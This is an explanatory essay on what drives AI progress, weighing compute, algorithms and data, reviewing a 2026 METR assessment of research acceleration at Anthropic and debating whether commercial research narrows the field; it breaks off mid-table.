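The main weakness of this work is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The training runs used less than 10¹⁸ operations, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusion concerns runs of about 10²², so a small error in the slope would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers but not LSTMs, which might do better with similar effort. The study also doesn't cover post-training or anything after 2023. It gives good reason to think that methods and scale are connected, but the 88%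 figure is too precise to rely on.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that developers needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate the largest advances in methods. A laboratory without enough compute might try a valuable idea on a small model and discard it.

### Better data

The missing factor could also be data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren argues that most of the gain not explained by compute comes from better data, so calling it "algorithmic progress" is misleading.

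In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by combining publicly available training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. For example, they trained models with GPT-2's 2019 recipe on 2025 data, and with a 2025 recipe on 2019 data. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave the same improvement as 12 times as much compute, and newer recipes the same as 3.7 times as much. Together they improved efficiency 15-fold over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablations, this is much less than the product of the separate gains, which is 44-fold.

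Patel and Han's models were small and their tests fairly easy, so the shares of the gain from computing and from better methods may differ at the frontier. A small model has little room for useless text, so careful filtering helps it more than it would help a large one. Many improvements in training methods, however, stop large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small models can't show.

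If much of the improvement comes from data, then money also buys part of what is counted as better methods in growth accounting. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice problems for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

Some of the gain credited to better methods also comes from uncounted compute. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so they attribute the benefit of the large model's training to a better method.

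### Gains that need both

Growth accounting can divide the credit cleanly between compute and methods only if each helps independently of the other. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion of the image-recognition study on which the 2024 equation builds, acknowledges that the study's approach assumes compute and methods can substitute for each other, and that the data can't test this assumption. A test would need models that combine, for example, very old methods with enormous amounts of compute, and hardly anyone has trained such models.

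In the example of the two methods, adopting the new method without extra compute doesn't reduce the error. Using 125,000 times more compute halves the error about 2.5 times with the old method and three times with the new one. The additional reduction requires both changes, and it is impossible to measure which of them caused it. Shapley values split the credit for it equally, but only by convention.

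A company that stopped increasing its compute would therefore lose both the direct benefit and some of the gains that look like better methods. By the same reasoning, better methods have helped large developers more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for small training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, better methods may have brought only about a 20-fold improvement in total, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

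It also complicates estimates of whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware. Forethought and others base these estimates partly on past efficiency gains, which they attribute to research. According to Epoch AI, the estimates would be higher if they used a faster rate of efficiency gains than threefold a year, and lower if they allowed for the gains that came from scaling up a few old ideas. After weighing both corrections, Epoch AI's author thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than he did before, though still possible.

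### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that methods improve according to the Jones equation, with the compute used for experiments as the only research effort. Since the steady growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the growth rate of effort, methods and training runs both follow compute:

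growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

These rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so if compute grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, its growth rate would halve and a doubling time of seven months would become fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated past compute growth by reconstructing OpenAI's spending on research and training from 2018 to 2025. For future growth, they used the company's own projections, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. On that path, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them would fall in the slow period.

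If extra compute has diminishing effects on the time horizon, the delays grow, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If the growth of compute halved while the workforce kept growing, growth in the time horizon would slow by 45% instead of 50%.

The model assumes that AI can't speed up research without more compute, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption. It also relies on data from a period when compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates, which makes it impossible to tell from the data which drives which. The same problem arises with Wright's law and Moore's law. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which keep methods roughly fixed. Longer time horizons went with more training compute in nearly the expected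 way, with some levelling off for the largest models. But they didn't test whether more experiments lead to better methods, which the forecast also requires.

The speed-up in 2024 is also a problem for the model, because training compute didn't start growing faster at the same time. Reasoning training probably increased the gain from each unit of compute. If that was a one-off increase, the model could still be roughly right about later years. The forecast is more convincing about the direction of change than about the dates.

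### Developers with less compute

Comparing companies is another way to test how much compute matters, though it may not avoid these problems. If compute matters most, developers with much less of it should keep falling further behind. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have attracted attention, as have Chinese companies, to which the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022.

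DeepSeek belongs to both groups. According to Epoch AI, it came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. A later DeepSeek model, V3.2-Exp, used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which had come out less than three months earlier. Including Grok 4 in MIRI's data gives estimates of improvement of more than a billionfold a year, because much smaller models reached similar scores within weeks.

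The time a trailing company takes to match the leader's results shows how fast methods are improving only if we also know how much compute each company used. If a company with a tenth of the leader's compute matches a result a year later, the compute needed for that result has fallen tenfold in a year. If it takes six months, the compute needed is falling at a rate of a hundredfold a year. But if both companies' compute is growing equally fast, a constant lag doesn't show that better methods can replace compute. A lag that stayed constant while the gap in compute widened would be better evidence. Export controls don't provide a clean test of this, because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already own and rent others abroad.

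The usual objection is that followers learn from leaders. They read published papers, see which approaches work, and can train on the leaders' outputs (distillation). If so, DeepSeek needed little compute partly because of the compute OpenAI and others had already used. Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped DeepSeek approach o1 so quickly, but notes an argument that it doesn't explain all of the Chinese companies' progress. Nobody outside the companies can say how much it contributed.

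Given this objection, these cases are good evidence only that a developer can catch up with much less compute than the leader used. Evidence that it could have led would require a company with little compute to reach a level that nobody had reached before.

GPT-5 comes closest to such a case, having set a new ECI record with about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. But OpenAI wasn't short of compute and was spending billions of dollars a year on experiments. GPT-5's success suggests that research compute can replace some of the compute in the final training run, but it doesn't suggest that a company could do without both.

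### The falling price of a fixed capability

Buyers notice better methods mainly through lower prices. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $60 per million tokens the model generated. In July 2024 it released GPT-4o mini, which scores slightly higher than the original GPT-4 on the Rosetta Stone scale, for 15 cents and 60 cents. The price of that capability fell 200-fold for input and 100-fold for output in sixteen months.

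The price per token is the compute used per token multiplied by the cost of that compute and the seller's markup. Cheaper hardware explains little of this fall. If performance per dollar improves by about 1.5-fold a year, hardware accounts for only about a 1.7-fold drop over the period. The rest must come from less computation per token, busier chips, or a lower markup.

Published prices don't show how much of the gain comes from computing and how much from better methods. If a company without rivals charges five times its costs, and competition later forces it to sell at cost, the price falls fivefold without any improvement in the technology. Investors can lower the price further by covering the company's losses.

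Spending more compute on training can also reduce the price per token. Patel and Han note that developers train models on up to 100 times more text than would give the best performance for the training budget, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. The lower price then looks like greater efficiency, although it came from a more expensive training run. A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens before it answers, so the price of a finished task can fall more slowly than the price of a token, or rise.

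## What investigations inside AI companies show

Outsiders see a model's prices and test scores only once a company releases it. The company's researchers see much more, including how unreleased models perform and how much compute went into each. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine this kind of data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is probably the most direct evidence on whether research at a leading company is speeding up, but the public can check little of it.

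### Access and redactions

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary of the assessment, their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

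METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions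 make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

The hidden evidence does not necessarily strengthen the case. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team also disagreed among themselves.

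### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR estimates that Anthropic's models' scores on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

Press reports give different ranges for this speed-up because they describe different estimates. The figures for other analysis choices and for all developers come from Bot Mutiny, and the system card's figure from Infobae. (A system card is the technical report that a company publishes with a model.)

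| Estimate | Recent rate compared with earlier rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9x | 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| The same estimate with other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x | The range of results |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | – |
| METR's overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2x | METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x |
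| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |

The confidence interval assumes that METR's main way of analysing the data is right. That assumption matters because the wider range of results includes 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration. The range of 1.3x to 3x, which some commentators have called a confidence interval, is METR's judgement after seeing all the evidence, including what was redacted.

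METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make 1.9x too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own record could be the better guide.

A sudden jump could also explain some of the gain. METR's data on unreleased models make it unlikely that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits METR's chart quite well. If so, progress has accelerated, but by less than the past year's gain suggests, because the jump won't recur every year.

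The index also covers a limited kind of work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's warning that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure in public models. The speed-up could also be larger than measured, because some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further recently, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

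### What caused the change

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure what did. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that help, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

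METR had not expected a large acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and much of AI progress depends on growing compute. If compute growth supplied half of the earlier progress and still supplies the same amount, growth accounting implies that better methods and data must now contribute 1.4 units a year instead of 0.5, or 2.8 times as much. Ho and colleagues found a wide range for the share due to methods, so the factor could be anywhere from 2 to 5.5.

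AI has contributed mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw signs that it soon might. According to METR, the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. They do not show that it did, since staff would probably also report great benefits from AI if a new training method had caused most of the acceleration.

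The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a serious rival explanation of this kind in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He or she argues that the 2024 trend break Epoch AI found was a speed-up in OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024, but they sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. If the whole field had accelerated both times, the record would now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, but it is not. Perhaps Anthropic began to benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

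This would explain why METR's figure is lower when it includes all developers, since the earlier rate for all developers already includes OpenAI's acceleration. It is also consistent with METR's finding about compute, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reasoning training without increasing its total compute any faster. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

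But METR, unlike nostalgebraist, saw Anthropic's internal records on reinforcement learning, and it concluded that AI's share of the acceleration had grown by October 2026. Both accounts could be right about different months if a new training method started the acceleration and AI assistance later sustained or increased it.

If late reasoning training is the whole cause of Anthropic's speedup, its progress should settle at a constant rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other companies with similar assistants should also speed up. Epoch AI's public index should help show which is happening. The record score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and it will soon have to rise faster if Anthropic stays in the lead and really is gaining 29 points a year on a comparable scale.

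### Why compute still matters

Progress may still depend on compute even if compute didn't cause it to accelerate. In the opening example, the vision field gained ten points a year because its budget doubled every year. Suppose a new method then added another ten points a year. The method would explain the whole acceleration, but the yearly gain would still fall by half if the budget stopped growing. Similarly, if compute growth supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, it still supplies about a quarter of today's faster progress.

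AI assistance also requires purchased compute. An engineer who keeps ten coding agents working all day needs chips to run the agents and more chips for the experiments they start. METR's confident statement is about training compute, so it doesn't rule out faster growth in these other uses. A company that couldn't afford this additional compute would lose much of the help that METR credits with the speed-up. Money can therefore contribute to the acceleration by paying for AI assistance to researchers, even if training runs grow no faster than before.

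METR saw no evidence that limits on training compute, experiments, data or algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more data. Even if METR is right, its finding shows only that Anthropic has enough compute for now, not that Anthropic could make progress without it.

### Anthropic's own account

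Anthropic has published its own estimates in system cards and in risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. METR has reviewed two of these risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of other evidence. It objected that Anthropic's staff survey was small and had coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating it.

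Anthropic addressed that possibility in its next report, in August. It told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

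The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because companies attach commitments to thresholds, and a reader told "not yet" will assume that the threshold is still some way off. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the assessment, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

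Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly, from at least 1.5x in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7x in the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

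Anthropic also reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

Such an extrapolation is risky because a share, like a benchmark score, can't grow past 100%, so its growth has to level off. People also probably hand over the easiest work first. If the last 10% is deciding which research to pursue, Claude could lead 90% of the work while people still determine how fast research moves. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and any error in those ratings could change as the models change.

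### OpenAI's real research tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters greatly overestimate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He points out that OpenAI's models fell behind METR's trend on real research tasks between June and October 2026. The models also fell far short of the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. Data from Google likewise show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

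He attributes this to benchmarks leaving out most of the complications of real work. A model may fix a bug in a test program within minutes but struggle with a research project in which two colleagues want different things and nobody has written down why the last attempt failed.

The argument is strong against people who treat METR's time horizon as the length of job that an AI can take over. It is weaker as evidence that progress isn't accelerating, because growth can fall far short of a forecast and still be rapid. Suppose a forecaster expects task lengths to double every three months. If AI models can do one-hour tasks in June, they should be able to do tasks of about two and a half hours in October. If they can do only hour-and-a-half tasks by then, the forecast has failed badly, but task lengths are still doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the period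 since 2019.

Researchers may also give models harder work as the models improve. If a researcher assigns only routine fixes in June but whole experiments in October, the success rate can stay flat while the model gets much better. OpenAI could largely avoid this problem by testing each new model on the same set of old tasks, though that would be closer to a benchmark.

Naam's evidence shows no continuing rise in the rate at OpenAI, but four months of data can't rule one out. The evidence also concerns a different company and kind of work from METR's assessment. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable detail. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while improving more slowly on the messier tasks that Naam cares about.

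### Self-reports and controlled trials

The largest estimates of how much AI helps come from the people who use it. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't necessarily speed up the company as a whole.

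Other surveys give lower figures. A forum post by wunan quotes an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The gap suggests that a few very high answers raised the mean.

In another survey, METR (2026) separated the speed of people's work from its value. Respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. They may have used AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart that took five minutes instead of an hour. That saves 55 minutes only if the chart was worth making. METR doubts the size of the reported gains partly because its own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents.

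A controlled trial shows why this doubt is reasonable. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

That trial is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the models it tested are far behind today's. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the results suggest that more recent models do speed developers up, but METR no longer trusts this kind of trial to show by how much. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay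 from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

Some developers who did take part held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts five of them to 12 minutes but doesn't help with the rest. AI would save four hours out of ten. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, METR will measure no saving. METR (2026) acknowledges that the speed-up among the missing developers and tasks could be much higher than the measured one.

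Coding agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer might run four agents at once and finish four tasks in two hours, although each would have taken one hour by hand. If a trial recorded only the time per task, each task would count as two hours, and AI would appear to have halved the developer's speed when it had doubled their output.

Both the trials and the surveys can be badly wrong, in different ways. The early trial is good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI helps or hinders their own work. It doesn't show that today's researchers are imagining the benefit, especially since some people now turn down paid work rather than do without the tools.

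### Why faster coding need not mean faster research

Company records avoid the problem of asking people for their impressions, but they count code more easily than discoveries. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. (Merging means adding finished code to the shared program.)

Research also involves choosing questions, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on coding. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the same work takes 26 hours, a speed-up of about 1.5x. Even if coding took no time, the other 24 hours would remain, limiting the speed-up to about 1.7x.

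That calculation assumes the researcher keeps working the same way. In practice, people do more of whatever becomes easier, such as testing five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to try. Economists often model this substitution by giving each input a weight. If coding has a weight of 0.4, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8 to the power 0.4, or about 2.3.

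Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard models, and under all of them coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that code is as good as it was before 2025 and no wordier. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If half of the new code were padding, the 2.3x gain in the example would fall to about 1.7x. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

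Anthropic has also claimed a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if this gain covers everything employees do, Anthropic's AI systems should be as useful to it as having staff who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article calls a gain that large very unlikely.

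Even a real fourfold gain for researchers wouldn't make the company's models improve four times as fast, because staff would still share a limited number of chips for experiments and part of the improvement would still come from larger training runs. Staff reports of a 12-fold gain and METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold faster pace measure different things, so both could be correct, though METR has good reason to distrust the staff reports.

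### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

METR's finding raises the question of whether AI-assisted research will now keep accelerating by itself. In a September 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each one-point gain in ECI raises research productivity by 9%, less than the 15% or so needed for research to keep accelerating this way.

At 14 points a year, a threshold of 15% a point would require AI to multiply research productivity about sevenfold every year. METR's survey suggests much slower growth. Its respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. The increase from 1.3 to 2 is only about 3% a point.

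Anthropic's polls suggest a stronger effect. If reported productivity doubled in four months while the company's models gained about ten points, it rose roughly 7% per point. Even if staff overstated their productivity threefold in every poll, the error would cancel out, because the estimate depends only on growth. But the polls were informal, and people with a newer model may exaggerate more than they did before, so the 7% is only a rough indication.

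METR's estimate implies that AI assistance has made methods improve about twice as fast as they otherwise would, if methods supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a loop too weak to sustain itself could eventually make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. The overall pace could therefore double without runaway growth, though it could also double in the early stages of a loop strong enough to sustain itself.

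Future progress should show which kind of loop Anthropic has. Under the same assumptions, the weaker loop would level off once Anthropic's models were improving about 2.2 times as fast as before October 2025. If progress kept accelerating well past that point without a matching increase in staff or compute, that would suggest that Cunningham and colleagues had underestimated the feedback or that it had grown stronger since. METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x contains 2.2x, so its data can't yet distinguish between the two loops.

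## Whether commercial research narrows the field

Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, they may not be getting much closer to AGI, because the approach Anthropic shares with its rivals may not lead there. Some critics argue that commercial money delays AGI even as it speeds up product development. They say it draws researchers to a single approach and gives companies a reason to keep their findings secret, while people with other ideas struggle to find funding and suitable computers.

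### The case that commerce slows progress

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said that researchers had openly shared all the best results four years earlier, and he blamed OpenAI for ending that. He also thought the company's success had started a rush into large language models that left little room for anything else. He called these models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

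Chollet's estimate is a guess about what would have happened without OpenAI, which nobody can observe. He also assumes that language models won't lead to AGI, because if they do, the rush into them wasn't a diversion. He defended that assumption two months later in a talk posted as *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, arguing that language models have fundamental weaknesses and that developers had covered some of them with superficial fixes that break easily.

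Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also doubts the dominant approach. The French business outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people learn by watching the world and acting in it. A language model can describe how to stack boxes, but LeCun thinks planning such a task reliably requires an internal model of how objects behave, learned largely from video and other sensory data. In late 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to start a company that builds models of this kind, so some commercial money does go to alternatives to language models.

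In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which lacked suitable hardware for decades until researchers began using graphics chips. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications involved. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

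Hooker worries that hardware now favours neural networks, as it once did not. Companies design AI chips around matrix multiplication because neural networks make money. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people keep using it for more than three years. Chip companies therefore prefer methods that already have customers. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. These networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised AI chips.

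An unusual idea may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware. We know that hardware held back neural networks in the 1980s because they worked once better machines became available, but most neglected ideas may simply be bad.

The hardware lottery can also speed up progress. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that it concentrates effort on methods that work on existing machines, as happened with AlexNet. But chip designers and researchers may keep tailoring chips and transformers to each other while neglecting alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. Researchers can influence hardware too, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms and software for promising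 hardware before it is widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it.

### Who does the research

If commerce narrows AI research, publication records should show companies gaining influence and the range of topics shrinking. Companies have clearly gained influence. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) documents the change in people, models and results.

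| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs taking jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading benchmark results, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |
| AI papers with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Companies produce a much smaller share of papers than of large models, because few universities can pay for a large training run. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of deep learning. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that companies carry out almost all of the training runs that use the most compute.

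These figures are now old, but the concentration has continued. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credited industry with nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. The 96% figure covered only the largest models, a narrower group, so the difference doesn't mean industry's share fell. According to Epoch AI, five companies owned most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns that concentrating the best models in a few companies could reduce competition in research. But companies' share of research is a poor measure of its variety, since a company with thousands of researchers could in principle explore more ideas than a hundred small university groups.

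### Whether the topics have narrowed

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of topics in AI research directly. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI. To identify topics, they used a program to group words that often appear together in the abstracts, then discarded vague groups, which left more than 550 topics. They then measured how evenly the papers were spread across these topics and how different the topics were from one another.

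On most of Klinger and colleagues' measures, the variety of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. They think it may have begun to fall, but they found no clear decline. AI research therefore became more varied in the early years of the deep learning boom, when large companies were already investing heavily, because researchers were applying one method to many new areas.

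In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, Klinger and colleagues found that research involving companies was less varied than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as language, vision, advertising and computing hardware, and did less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. In a comparison of 188 individual organisations, most estimates also showed less variety at companies than at other institutions, but only five of the 18 differences were clearly distinguishable from zero.

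Companies took part in only about a tenth of the research, so their own papers can't have narrowed the field much. They may have narrowed it more by influencing other researchers. Papers involving companies averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers, and the advantage remained about twofold after Klinger and colleagues accounted for topic and year. Companies also work most closely with elite American universities such as Stanford and MIT, whose research is comparatively narrow too. This fits Chollet's account, but citations don't show that companies changed anyone's direction. Companies and universities may both have moved toward deep learning because it worked. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive and doesn't establish a cause.

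A field can narrow while the number of people working on alternatives grows. Imagine a field with 1,000 researchers, half of whom work outside the dominant approach. If commercial excitement brings the total to 10,000 and only 10% work on alternatives, their number doubles from 500 to 1,000. The number falls only if their share drops below 5%. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are based on shares and may miss growth in the absolute range of ideas. For Chollet's argument, the number of people working on alternatives probably matters more than their share, as do the money and machines they have.

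The data end more than two years before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the rush that Chollet complained about. More recent studies of narrowing mostly concern scientists who use AI as a tool. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study by the sociologist James Evans and co-authors, published in *Nature* in 2026. The study found that scientists who use AI write more papers and receive more citations, but their research concentrates on a smaller set of popular questions. This is a reason to take the worry seriously, though it doesn't show whether AI research itself has narrowed.

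### Why more papers need not mean more progress

AI papers made up 20% of everything posted on arXiv in the first half of 2020, and 60% of all the AI papers there had appeared since 2018. In a very large field, extra papers may make it harder for a new idea to get attention, so this growth doesn't necessarily mean that progress is accelerating.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many. AI was one of the ten largest subjects they plotted.

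Chu and Evans expected crowding to hurt new ideas in two ways. Overloaded readers rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, so authors present their work as a small addition to something familiar. New ideas also compete for attention before any of them can spread. They compare this to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one grain can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with each other.

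They also used a measure of disruption, which shows whether later authors treat a paper as a replacement for earlier work:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite the references but not the new paper. If a is 30, b is 10 and c is 60, D is 0.2. A positive D suggests that the new paper displaced its predecessors, and a negative D suggests that it built on them.

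| Papers published in the subject that year | Papers with positive D | Papers among the most disruptive 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
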